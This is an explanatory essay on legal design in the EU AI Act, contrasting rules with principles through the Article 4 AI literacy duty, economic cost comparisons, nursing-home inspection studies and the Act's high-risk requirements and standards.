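# Principles-based and rules-based AI regulation, and what a general duty of AI literacy can achieve

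## Principles, rules and the AI literacy duty

Lawmakers who regulate how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence must decide how much to settle in advance. They can enact broad binding principles, such as fairness or human oversight, and leave companies, regulators and courts to work out what each one requires in a given case. They can also ban specific practices and spell out in detail what the makers of a risky system must do. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly takes the detailed approach. The European Commission calls it the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI in its online overview of the law, *AI Act*.

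Article 4 of the Act is an exception. It obliges every organisation that supplies AI systems, or uses them professionally, to support "AI literacy" among the people who work with them. A hospital with a diagnostic system and a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot must both meet this duty, and each may decide how. Lawmakers reworded the article in July 2026, partly because they thought the first version too burdensome for small firms. Whether such an open duty can achieve much is part of a much older debate about how to write laws.

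### Rules and principles

A rule is a legal norm whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts. If the speed limit is 70 miles per hour, a driver doing 75 has broken it, whatever the weather, the state of the car or the driver's skill. A principle is a broad norm whose content someone has to work out from the facts of each case. "Drive with due care" is a principle. Driving at 50 miles per hour may satisfy it on a dry motorway but breach it in fog.

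Legal theorists usually call such a broad norm a "standard". In the economic analysis *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes a rule, which is given its content before people act, from a standard, which is given its content afterwards. "Principle" is less likely to confuse readers in European AI law, where a "harmonised standard" is a technical document.

The same contrast appears in AI law. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools. An employer considering software that reads the mood of call-centre staff from their voices can look up the ban and decide not to buy it. If the law only required employers to "use AI fairly", whether the employer could use the software would depend on what it was for, what the staff knew about it and what happened to those it marked as sullen, and a regulator or judge might not decide until years later.

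Most laws mix rules and principles. The emotion ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, and somebody has to decide what counts as a safety reason. A newer ban, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent ("nudification" apps), relies more on principles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, added it to the Act. A company that sells an app for this purpose breaks the ban outright. If a general image generator could foreseeably produce such pictures, the ban applies a principle instead, and the outcome depends on whether the maker put "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place. It is therefore useful to compare provisions by how much of their content is settled when people have to start obeying them. Nearly all of the emotion ban's content is settled by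 then, but rather little of Article 4's is.

### Who has duties under the AI Act

The Act places most duties on providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, defines both. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A software house that sells a tool for sorting job applications is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the tool to sort its applicants is a deployer. If the chain builds its own tool and runs it under its own name, it is both. The applicants are neither, and the Act, which calls them "affected persons", puts no literacy duty on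 them.

The AI Act's obligations for providers and deployers come in four layers. The top layer prohibits nine practices, by the Commission's count, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The second sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in categories that the Act lists, such as recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and the safety components of surgical robots. The third requires transparency. Chatbots must be identified as automated, AI-made content must carry a marker that software can detect, and deepfakes must be labelled. *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026) explains these duties for small businesses. The fourth layer binds the providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other firms build their products. They must document the model, pass information to those firms, keep a copyright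 policy and publish a summary of the training data. The literacy duty in Article 4 covers every provider and deployer of an AI system, whatever the risk. The Commission thinks most AI systems pose limited or no risk. For a firm that uses only the most harmless of them, Article 4 is almost the only part of the Act that calls for any action.

### What Article 4 requires

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and the harm it can cause. It currently requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. In doing so, they must consider those people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people on whom the systems will be used. They need not guarantee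 that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

"Others" includes people who are not employees. The European Commission's 2025 questions and answers on the duty, as reproduced by AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, interpret the term as people broadly under the organisation's remit, such as a contractor, a service provider or even a client. The duty has since been reworded, but the phrase they interpret is unchanged. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, the German supervisor's guidance on the new text, also includes contractors and service providers, and makes no exception for small organisations or those that use only chatbots.

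Lawyers in continental Europe distinguish between obligations of result and obligations of means. An obligation of result is a duty to guarantee a stated outcome, such as a courier's duty to deliver a parcel. An obligation of means is a duty to make an appropriate effort, whatever the outcome. A doctor, for example, normally owes a patient careful treatment, and the patient's death does not in itself put the doctor in breach. Article 4 creates an obligation of means, and its text has left no doubt about this since July 2026. An insurer that runs a sensible course therefore complies even if a claims handler learns nothing from it, while an insurer that does nothing is in breach even if no claim ever goes wrong.

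Article 4 is easy to confuse with the Act's stricter provision on competence, Article 26(2). Cabral (2025), writing on a blog about EU law, distinguishes the two. Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes closer to an obligation of result, because training the overseer is no defence if the overseer is still not competent. It also applies only to a few named people and a limited class of systems, whereas Article 4 extends to everyone who uses the company chatbot.

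### The calendar

The Act's duties start on different dates, several of which the Digital Omnibus changed. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the text of the Omnibus.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions and the literacy duty apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models apply |
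| 27 July 2026 | The new wording of Article 4 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply; enforcement begins, including for AI literacy |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems for nudification and child sexual abuse material applies |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements apply to high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements apply to high-risk systems in regulated products |

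The Commission had earlier said that national supervision of the literacy duty would start on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The one-day discrepancy matters less than the eighteen months from February 2025, when organisations owed the duty but no market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises the Act, was yet policing it. When supervision began, the wording that the authorities had to apply was about a week old.

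The high-risk requirements were also due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards for compliance and many of the national authorities were not ready on time. A system already on the market when the requirements take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The delay gives Article 4 a larger role than its drafters can have planned. Until December 2027, a bank that scores loan applicants with AI has no duty under Article 26(2) to put a competent person in charge of oversight, so its only duty under the Act concerning its loan officers' competence comes from Article 4.

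### Four tests of regulatory work

A legal duty works as regulation if it guides conduct, if an authority can enforce it, if it changes what people do, and if it covers cases that specific rules miss. A duty can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

Guidance concerns whether a person who wants to obey a law can find out beforehand what to do. The ban on emotion recognition at work passes this test, at least outside its exceptions. A Montana speed law failed it completely. In March 1996 a patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving his nearly new Camaro at a steady 85 miles per hour on a dry, almost empty highway. The statute set no numerical limit. It required a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper" and listed factors to consider, such as traffic, brakes, the width of the road and the view ahead. The patrolman thought 85 too fast for a narrow road with hills and curves,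 but he offered no opinion on what speed would have been right. When the case reached the Montana Supreme Court, the judges asked the state's Attorney General what speed would be safe from prosecution on a clear day, on a dry road, in a new car with good brakes. He said that it depended, and he agreed that a driver would not know. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the court struck down the speed clause as unconstitutionally vague. The list of factors did not save it, because the statute gave drivers no way to weigh one factor against another.

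A rule is enforceable if an official can tell a breach from compliance, and another official with the same facts would reach the same conclusion. The duty to make chatbots identify themselves passes easily, because an inspector can check by opening the chat window. Montana's law failed this test too, and the Montana Supreme Court treated this as a separate defect. The state had about 190 officers on the road and no guidelines on when a speed became an offence, so the limit on a given stretch was whatever the officer on duty thought it was. The ruling concerned a criminal offence under an American constitution and has no legal bearing on Article 4. But Article 4 raises the same practical difficulty, because twenty-seven member states have to supervise a duty to take "measures" and the text does not fix how much is enough.

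The third test, changed behaviour, requires observation rather than just a reading of the law, ideally a comparison of what people did with and without the duty. For example, a firm's staff may tend to accept an AI tool's summaries even when they are wrong, which researchers call overreliance. If the firm trains them because of Article 4, and they then catch more of the errors, the duty has passed the test. If the firm instead sends round the supplier's manual and collects signatures, it has a record of compliance, but its staff still make the same mistakes. The Commission seems to have had a similar concern. According to Inside Privacy's summary of its 2025 answers, merely asking staff to read the instructions for use may well be insufficient. A stricter rule would not necessarily do better. A law that required every employee to hold an AI certificate would be clear and very easy to check,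 but it could still leave daily work unchanged.

Rules tend to do poorly on the last test, coverage, because somebody has to think of a case before a rule can name it. The AI Act's eight original prohibitions, which applied from February 2025, did not include nudification apps. As the apps spread, the European Union had to amend the list, and the new ban applied only from 2 December 2026. Montana's statutes on careless and reckless driving pass the test. The judges who threw out the speed clause pointed out that the state could still use these statutes to punish drivers who lost control or endangered others. Such general duties also cover a driver who is well within any speed limit but looking at his phone. The legislature adopted numerical speed limits the following year, as the radio station KMPT recalls in *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, so Montana ended up with a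 specific rule for speed and general duties for other dangerous driving.

Article 4 applies broadly, including to uses of AI that no list in the Act mentions, but it requires only measures to build understanding, which limits the harms it can address. It may help an office worker who trusts a fluent but wrong answer. It would have done little about nudification apps, because their makers and users generally know what the apps are for.

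## Choosing between a principle and a rule

The European Union could have written Article 4 as a rule requiring, for example, that everyone who uses an AI system at work take a four-hour course every year. A hospital and a bakery would both have known what they had to do, and an inspector could have checked compliance in ten minutes. But someone would first have had to decide the length of the course, its syllabus and who counts as a user, and a radiologist would have taken the same course as an apprentice who writes the bakery's adverts.

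### What each form costs

Kaplow compares rules and principles (which he calls "standards") by who decides what the law requires, and when. With a rule, the lawmaker decides most of this once, so a rule usually takes more work to write. With a principle, each firm decides it when choosing how to act, and a judge or official decides it again in each dispute, so a principle usually takes more work to apply.

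An inequality expresses the trade-off. Let F be the cost of drafting the law, n the number of firms that each pay a for advice on what it requires, and m the number of disputes that each cost j to decide. The subscript R stands for the rule and S for the standard. The rule is cheaper overall when

F_R − F_S < n(a_S − a_R) + m(j_S − j_R)

The left side is the extra cost of drafting the rule, and the right side is what firms and courts save because the rule is easier to apply.

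In an invented example, a rule costs €20 million to draft and a principle costs €2 million. The law applies to 100,000 firms, and each pays €300 for advice under the rule or €500 under the principle. Leaving aside the cost of disputes, the rule costs €18 million more to draft but saves the firms €20 million on advice, so it is cheaper overall by €2 million. With fewer than 90,000 firms, the principle would be cheaper.

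Now suppose the technology changes and the lawmaker has to redraft the rule once, at full price, while the principle can stay as it is. The rule's extra drafting cost rises to €38 million while its saving stays at €20 million, so the principle is cheaper by €18 million. The rule would now need more than 190,000 firms to pay for itself, even if none of them bought fresh advice on the new text. On these figures, the choice depends mostly on how many people have to apply the law and how long its wording lasts.

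Kaplow also argues that if people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose content is settled later. A bakery that would pay €300 for a clear answer may refuse to pay €500 for a lawyer's letter that leaves the question open, and guess or do nothing instead. The sum above would count that as a saving of €500 and make the principle look cheaper than it is. So the inequality compares the two forms fairly only if firms would behave about equally well under both.

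### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and evasion

The sum also leaves out the harm a law does when it requires the wrong thing. A rule is over-inclusive if it applies where its purpose gives no reason to, and under-inclusive if it fails to apply where its purpose does. A rule requiring the four-hour course would be over-inclusive for an engineer who builds AI systems and under-inclusive for a claims handler who needs two days to learn when a fraud score is misleading.

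*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) describes a case from a Chicago nursing home, where regulations did not let a man and a woman in adjoining rooms share a toilet. An inspector found two residents in this situation but did not cite the home, because neither could use the toilet and a move would have upset them. He warned the managers that another inspector might cite them for it. The rule was clear, but the home could not predict how inspectors would apply it.

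Lawmakers can improve the fit of a rule by adding categories and exceptions. Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) discusses how detailed a law should be and when its content is decided in separate parts. A speed limit is a rule whether it is one number for the whole country or a table of numbers for different roads, vehicles and weather. People who call rules crude are often comparing a very simple rule with a principle that a careful judge applies to every fact of the case.

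Detailed rules also have drawbacks. Braithwaite and Braithwaite draw on the legal scholar Colin Diver, who named three defects of regulatory drafting: vagueness, over-inclusion and complexity. They argue that no wording can cure vagueness without making the rules over-inclusive and complex. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, a law review article, argues that past a certain point, more complexity makes legal requirements less certain.

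People can also use a precise text to work out what they can get away with. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, uses the term "creative compliance" for obeying the form of a rule while avoiding its substance. Braithwaite and Braithwaite write that if inspectors count how many nursing home residents attend activities, administrators will have sleeping residents wheeled in to raise the number. Similarly, an employer could meet the four-hour rule by letting the training video play in a background tab.

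It is harder to evade a principle in this way, because a firm that defeats the purpose has broken the law. But someone then has to decide what the purpose requires, which gives them power. Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), thinks people often overstate the case for rules based on certainty and predictability, and he concentrates on how rules allocate power. The legislature decides how much training is enough under the four-hour rule, whereas under Article 4 the employer decides first and a market surveillance authority may disagree later. A lawmaker might prefer the rule simply because voters elect legislators but not employers or inspectors. Sales (2025), a British judge, stresses Parliament's democratic character in a speech on statute and flexibility. He says Parliament sometimes enacts open-textured standards such as reasonableness, but can generally make laws that are strictly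 worded and much more certain in application.

### Nursing-home inspection in two countries

Strict wording does not always lead to consistent application. Braithwaite and Braithwaite assumed that it would when they began comparing nursing-home regulation across countries in 1987. Australia had just adopted 31 broad standards, which are principles in the sense used here. One called for a "homelike environment", and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards in 1986, and many states added their own, so most inspectors were checking over a thousand. The researchers found the Australian standards rather embarrassing and told American regulators that the standards were only a start.

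They then tested how consistently Australian inspectors applied the standards. In 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, an experienced nurse inspected the home at the same time as the official team of two or three. The nurse and the team each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", and did not discuss the standards with each other until both had finished. The reliability coefficient for a home's total score was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Even on the homelike environment, the nurse and the team independently gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they had conferred.

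The American figures came from earlier studies by other researchers. In Wisconsin, a federal team inspected 20 homes about a month after the state inspectors. The two teams cited 437 deficiencies in all and agreed on only 8% of them. In Tennessee, a second team visited 21 homes a day after the first and cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first had cited. In New York and Massachusetts, two teams inspected 13 homes at the same time and agreed on 58% of the deficiencies.

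The contrast is probably smaller than it appears, because the Australian score includes agreement that a home has met a standard, whereas the American percentages count only faults. The time between visits may also matter, since the American teams that inspected together agreed much more often. Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly answer these objections by noting that their raters agreed about failures as readily as about passes, and that in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more faults than the first, although the homes had had time to fix some. They also concede that the samples were small, that all the studies had design flaws and that their hypothesis "may simply not be true".

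Their observations of 103 inspections are more persuasive, because they explain how detailed rules could produce inconsistent results. No inspector could keep a thousand regulations in mind. American teams formed a general impression of what was wrong and then looked for a regulation to cite. The same problem could become one citation or three, depending on how hard they searched. They marked the remaining standards as met, often without considering them. One inspector said that they used 10% of the state regulations repeatedly and never used most of the others. The long list therefore gave inspectors more discretion, although its drafters wanted to give them less. An Australian team could go through the evidence on all 31 standards together, and then had to justify its ratings to the home's managers.

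But consistent inspectors can still be wrong. American teams watched how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem the Australian visits consistently missed. The agreement in Australia also took effort to build, as some 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. And the study measured agreement only within each state. Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought there were serious inconsistencies between states, which is a bad sign for Article 4, which authorities in twenty-seven countries have to apply.

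John Braithwaite later developed these findings into a general theory in *Rules and Principles* (2002). He argued that rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and no large economic interests are at stake, but that principles give more certainty when the conduct is complex and changing and a lot of money depends on it. Firms with enough at stake will pay lawyers to find gaps in a rule, the lawmaker will fill each gap with another rule, and the added rules will create new gaps. He thought the most certain arrangement for such conduct was a binding principle supported by non-binding rules, especially if regulators and firms regularly discussed what the principle meant.

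Tax law has this problem of gaps, and many countries have added general provisions against abuse to their detailed codes. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, a legal analysis that draws on Braithwaite's ideas, calls such provisions notoriously difficult to apply in common-law countries with long, detailed tax legislation, but also arguably essential to public trust in the system. So a principle may not bring much certainty if lawmakers add it late to thousands of pages of rules.

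AI literacy meets only some of Braithwaite's conditions for preferring a principle. Uses of AI are complex and change quickly, which favours a principle, but few firms would pay for an elaborate legal scheme to avoid training their staff, and they are more likely to train them cheaply and badly.

### Black's paradoxes

Braithwaite's preferred arrangement needs a capable regulator. Black studied regulators that tried to base a whole regime on principles. Her main example was the UK's Financial Services Authority, which was promoting "principles-based" regulation in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis made the idea much less popular.

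She distinguishes four forms. Regulation is principles-based in a formal sense if the legal texts contain principles, even if they don't change how anyone supervises. It is principles-based in substance if the regulator and firms work in a principles-based way, whether or not the texts contain principles. She calls a regime with both features "full" principles-based regulation. In the "polycentric" form, people other than regulators and firms also help to work out what the principles mean. The text of Article 4 alone creates only the formal kind, and the other forms depend on how authorities and organisations behave.

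Black then sets out seven paradoxes, most of which are benefits of principles that can turn into their opposites. A principle can make a law's purpose plain to a manager but make the law harder for the firm's lawyer to interpret. It can also help or hinder communication between regulators and firms. Firms are free to comply in new ways, but they may copy whatever seems safest because they do not know what the enforcers will accept. Regulators are free to respond to problems that nobody foresaw, but they too may settle into cautious interpretations, particularly when politicians give little support to tough enforcement.

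Two more paradoxes arise inside the firm. Principles give the compliance department a bigger role, which may overload it. Black cites research that found that compliance was the least developed part of financial firms' internal controls. Principles can also encourage an ethical culture, but they require a firm to take a risk-based approach to compliance. People used to weighing the risks of a breach may stop asking whether the conduct is right.

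The last paradox is that a principles-based regime can build trust between the regulator and firms, but hardly works unless they already trust each other. Firms have to believe that the regulator will not use hindsight to punish a reasonable interpretation, and the regulator has to believe that firms want to do more than the minimum.

If that trust is missing, guidance tends to become a set of rules in practice. A nervous firm asks what would be enough, and the regulator publishes an example. Other firms copy it because it looks safe, and inspectors come to expect it. If a national authority published a model training plan of four hours, Article 4 could end up working much like a four-hour rule, even though lawmakers never wrote one. Black observed that the Financial Services Authority still had a handbook of several thousand pages after it moved towards principles.

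In her view, going back to detailed rules would not necessarily avoid these paradoxes. She recommends that lawmakers use tiers instead, with detailed rules beneath the principles in the areas that need them, and principles to stop firms from exploiting gaps in the rules.

### The argument about AI

Supporters of principles for AI usually argue first that the technology changes quickly and rules fall behind. A rule about what chatbots may say, for example, does not cover a system that sends emails and deletes files on its user's behalf. They also point out that regulators know less than developers about what a system can do and what a safeguard would cost. A developer who expects a costly rule has a reason to exaggerate that cost when the regulator asks. A principle leaves the details to developers, who have the knowledge to work them out.

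A principle leaves a firm to interpret its own duty, and the firm profits from a lenient interpretation. A conscientious firm cannot tell how much it must do and may spend far too much. Enforcement is also difficult. An authority with few technical staff will struggle to contradict a developer who insists that its safeguards are adequate, and a court may be reluctant to uphold a fine if nobody could have said beforehand what the firm had to do.

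*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this debate to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. A law could require only that these systems be safe and secure, or it could require developers to test them for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. The paper places these options on a spectrum and allows different requirements to fall at different points along it. It recommends that lawmakers begin with high-level principles, that regulators closely oversee how developers comply, and that governments urgently build the capacity for this oversight. It adds that the law should probably rely more on rules over time.

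This recommendation rests on three assumptions: that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The European Union postponed its high-risk requirements partly because technical standards were lacking, which gives some support to the second assumption. But the same amendment bans nudification apps, which suggests that lawmakers can write a fairly specific prohibition once they know which harm they want to stop.

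The plan is weakest before the rules are in place. If regulators lack the staff or access to oversee developers closely, developers will in effect judge their own compliance and will have little reason to help the regulator write stricter rules later. The whole approach therefore depends on close oversight, and a government that cannot provide it soon would have a better case for starting with a few crude but checkable rules.

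The argument for regulating frontier AI by principle does not fully apply to a literacy duty, because only a handful of companies build frontier systems. If the law binds ten developers, and each pays €1 million more for advice under the principle, the rule would save them €10 million in total, less than the extra €18 million it costs to draft in the invented example above. A regulator can also meet ten companies every month, but not every shop and clinic that uses a chatbot. So if a principle is the right form for Article 4, the main reason has to be the variety of people and uses the article covers.

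### When each form works better

A review of goals-based and rules-based regulation, published by the UK Government, lists many factors that affect which approach is suitable, including the pace of innovation, the potential for harm, the information available to the regulator and the attitude of the firms.

A rule works best when many people do much the same thing, the activity changes slowly and an inspector can easily see a breach. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot is a good example. Under a principle, thousands of firms would pay for advice on the same question and get nearly the same answer. A rule is also safer when the regulator is weak or has good reason to distrust the firms, provided that the rule is hard to satisfy on paper alone.

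A principle is better than a rule when cases differ so much that any single instruction would be wrong for most of them, when the technology would soon make a detailed rule obsolete, or when firms know much more than the regulator about how to prevent the harm. It is also better when firms have a strong financial interest in finding gaps in the rules. But a principle needs a regulator with enough skilled staff to question what firms say, and a regular way for the regulator and firms to agree on what the principle requires.

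For AI literacy, these conditions conflict. The very large number of organisations favours a rule, while the difference between a hospital's needs and a bakery's favours a principle. Braithwaite's combination of a binding principle and non-binding rules would ease the conflict. In the invented example with 100,000 firms, the authority might spend €1 million on worked examples for common situations, cutting the cost of advice under the principle from €500 to €350 per firm. Compared with this combination, the rule would cost €17 million more to draft and save firms only €5 million on advice. The bakery could follow an example almost for free, and the hospital could still design training for its radiologists.

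## How the EU AI Act turns principles into rules

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament proposed something close to Braithwaite's combination for the whole AI Act. It adopted amendments that placed binding general principles above the Act's detailed requirements. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators later dropped the article on general principles but kept the detailed requirements, many of which turn the same principles into more specific duties.

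### Parliament's general principles

In the text that the European Parliament adopted, everyone with duties under the Act had to "make their best efforts" to develop and use AI in line with six principles: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, and social and environmental well-being. The text briefly explained each one. Fairness, for example, meant including diverse people, promoting equal access, and avoiding the discrimination and bias that the law already prohibits.

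The principles came from the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. Parliament left out one of the guidelines' seven principles, accountability. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a paper on trust in AI, explains that the guidelines were voluntary and that the experts also produced a checklist for organisations to assess themselves.

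Parliament's article may not have changed much. Its first paragraph created a duty, but its second weakened it. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would comply with the principles by meeting the Act's detailed requirements. For other systems, they could apply the principles through transparency duties, technical standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations". For example, an insurer that uses AI to set car insurance premiums would fall outside the Act's high-risk list, which includes pricing for life and health insurance but not car insurance. The first paragraph would have required the insurer to try to keep unfair bias out of its prices, but the insurer could have cited the second to argue that the article gave it nothing new to do.

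Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, in trilogues, three-way talks that include the Commission. The Council's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note with a table of the competing texts, marked the article on general principles as unresolved on 24 November, and the Council's own draft had no equivalent. The note listed twelve political issues for the meeting on 6 December, including prohibitions, fines and foundation models, but not the general principles. The article does not appear in the final Act.

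The note gives no reason for dropping the article. A likely explanation is that the Council had never wanted it and Parliament lost little by giving it up, since most of its practical content would remain in the requirements for high-risk systems. The AI literacy article that Parliament had placed next to it became Article 4.

The principles are in the Act's preamble, which helps people interpret the Act but creates no duties. *Recital 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists all seven, including accountability, and calls them "non-binding". Another recital encourages providers to voluntarily adopt further requirements from the guidelines.

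In *The AI Act*, a book chapter written during the negotiations, Mantelero (2025) criticises the Act for lacking a core of principles. He points out that European laws on biomedicine and data protection have principles adapted to their subjects. He does not think Parliament's list of principles filled this gap. Its privacy principle merely referred to existing privacy law, and he considers the aim "to benefit all human beings" unrealistic because some legitimate uses of AI leave certain people worse off. He finds the principles on robustness and transparency more useful, although operators could have met the transparency principle in many ways.

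If Mantelero is right, the Act lost little guidance when the article was removed. It may have lost some coverage, because a court could have used a general principle to interpret the law in a case nobody had foreseen.

### Fairness, transparency and oversight as duties

*From Bias to Accountability* (2025), a paper on auditing AI that works with geographic data, describes how Articles 8 to 15 of the Act turned the principles into binding obligations for high-risk systems. The supermarket chain's tool for sorting job applications is an example, because recruitment is on the high-risk list. The articles will apply to such tools from December 2027.

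The Act turns fairness mainly into a duty about data. Under Article 10, the provider has to manage how it collects, labels and prepares the data for training and testing the tool. It must look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any it finds. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Because the provider must also keep technical documentation, an inspector can check whether it looked for bias, what it found and what it did about it.

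The Act does not specify how representative the training data must be. Suppose the provider trained the tool on the records of 10,000 people whom the chain hired in the past, 8,000 of them men. The data accurately represent past employees but not today's applicants, half of whom are women. Article 10 refers to the tool's purpose and the people it will assess, which suggests comparing the data with today's applicants. But it sets no threshold for representativeness and no limit on the gap between men's and women's chances of an interview. Even data with equal numbers of men and women could produce a tool that favours men, if the managers who made the past decisions favoured them. A provider can therefore manage its data well and still sell an unfair tool, though the employer who uses it remains subject to equality law.

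A provider may need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to look for bias, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU set a fairly specific rule for this. Providers may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must keep it secure, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

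The Act sets different transparency duties for different audiences. Article 13, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke publishes, protects the deployer. The provider has to supply instructions that cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, among other things, and an inspector can check each of these. The article also requires the tool to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, which is harder to check. If the tool gives an applicant 62 points out of 100, the number alone is probably not enough. A list of the five factors that lowered the score might be enough, but perhaps not for a recruiter who has to read 300 applications by Friday.

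The applicant gets much less information. Under Article 26, the chain must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. Article 50 protects people who talk to an AI system or see what it produces, whether or not the system is high-risk. Its duty to disclose that a chatbot is automated is one of the Act's clearest rules, but it does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Its duty to mark AI-made content in a machine-readable way is less precise, because the marks need only be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible. Providers can follow a code of practice on marking, but this does not create a legal presumption that they comply. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking.

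Article 14 makes human oversight a design requirement. The provider must build the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An inspector can check for a stop button and test whether a rejection can be reversed, but it is much harder to tell from the software whether recruiters ever use these controls.

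For one use, identifying people at a distance (for example by their faces), the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration and border control where the law treats it as disproportionate. The rule is easy to check, but both people can still make the same mistake and confirm a wrong match.

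### Requiring competence in Article 26(2) and Article 4

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people and give them the support they need, since a stop button is of little use if the person next to it does not know when to press it.

The phrase "necessary competence" in Article 26(2) is about as open as anything in Article 4, but the duty is more specific because it ties the competence to a person, a system and a task. An inspector can ask the supermarket chain who oversees the recruitment tool and compare what that person knows with the provider's instructions. If the provider warns in them that the tool scores translated CVs too low, and the overseer does not know this, the chain will find it hard to argue that she is competent. Article 13, which requires these instructions, therefore provides part of the standard for judging compliance with Article 26(2). No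 comparable document lists what each of 200 employees needs to know about a general chatbot that they all use differently.

Article 26(2) also requires that the person overseeing the system have the authority to act, which training cannot provide. Suppose a recruiter sees that the tool has wrongly rejected a good candidate, but only head office can change a score. Her employer would be in breach of Article 26(2) however good her training was, though the training would probably be enough for Article 4.

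Article 4 covers the buyer who uses an AI forecast to order the chain's vegetables, the lawyer who asks a chatbot about a lease, and the engineers who built the recruitment tool and chose its training data. Article 26(2) applies to none of them. To write equally precise rules for these people, lawmakers would have to define an overseer, a task and a set of instructions for almost every use of AI at work.

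### How harmonised standards finish the job

Lawmakers expected providers to need help interpreting Articles 10 to 15. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write harmonised standards and publishes references to those it accepts. A provider that follows one of these accepted standards is presumed to meet the requirement it covers. A standard for Article 10 might specify how to compare training data with the people a tool will assess, which groups to test separately and how to record the results. The provider of the recruitment tool could then follow a procedure instead of guessing what "sufficiently representative" means.

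Providers need not follow the standards if they can show that they meet the requirements in another way. For high-risk systems, the Act therefore comes close to Braithwaite's arrangement of a binding principle with non-binding rules beneath it. However, this gives technical committees a lot of power, and Mantelero objects that standards bodies are not suited to deal with fundamental rights. Engineers may be the right people to decide how to measure a gap between men's and women's scores, but they have no special claim to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

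Lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements partly because the standards were late. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU explained that keeping the original date would have risked significantly raising compliance costs. They gave providers of listed systems such as recruitment tools another sixteen months, and providers of AI in regulated products another year.

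Legally, the requirements could have applied without the standards. Providers would have interpreted the broad terms themselves, and authorities and courts would have corrected their mistakes, which is how a principle normally works. Parliament and the Council worried about the cost and about different interpretations in different countries, so in effect they treated Articles 10 to 15 as unfinished rules. Yet they had let Article 4 apply from February 2025 without any harmonised standard on AI literacy. The difference makes some sense, because a firm can correct a mistake about Article 4 by running another training course but may have to rebuild its product if it misjudges Article 10.

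The requirements will apply on the new dates even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers postpone them a second time. The Commission can also write "common specifications", which create the same presumption of compliance.

### The ban on sexualised images

Standards cannot help with a harm that the Act's requirements do not mention. In early 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in revealing clothes. The AI Act's prohibitions did not cover this, but several other laws applied to parts of it.

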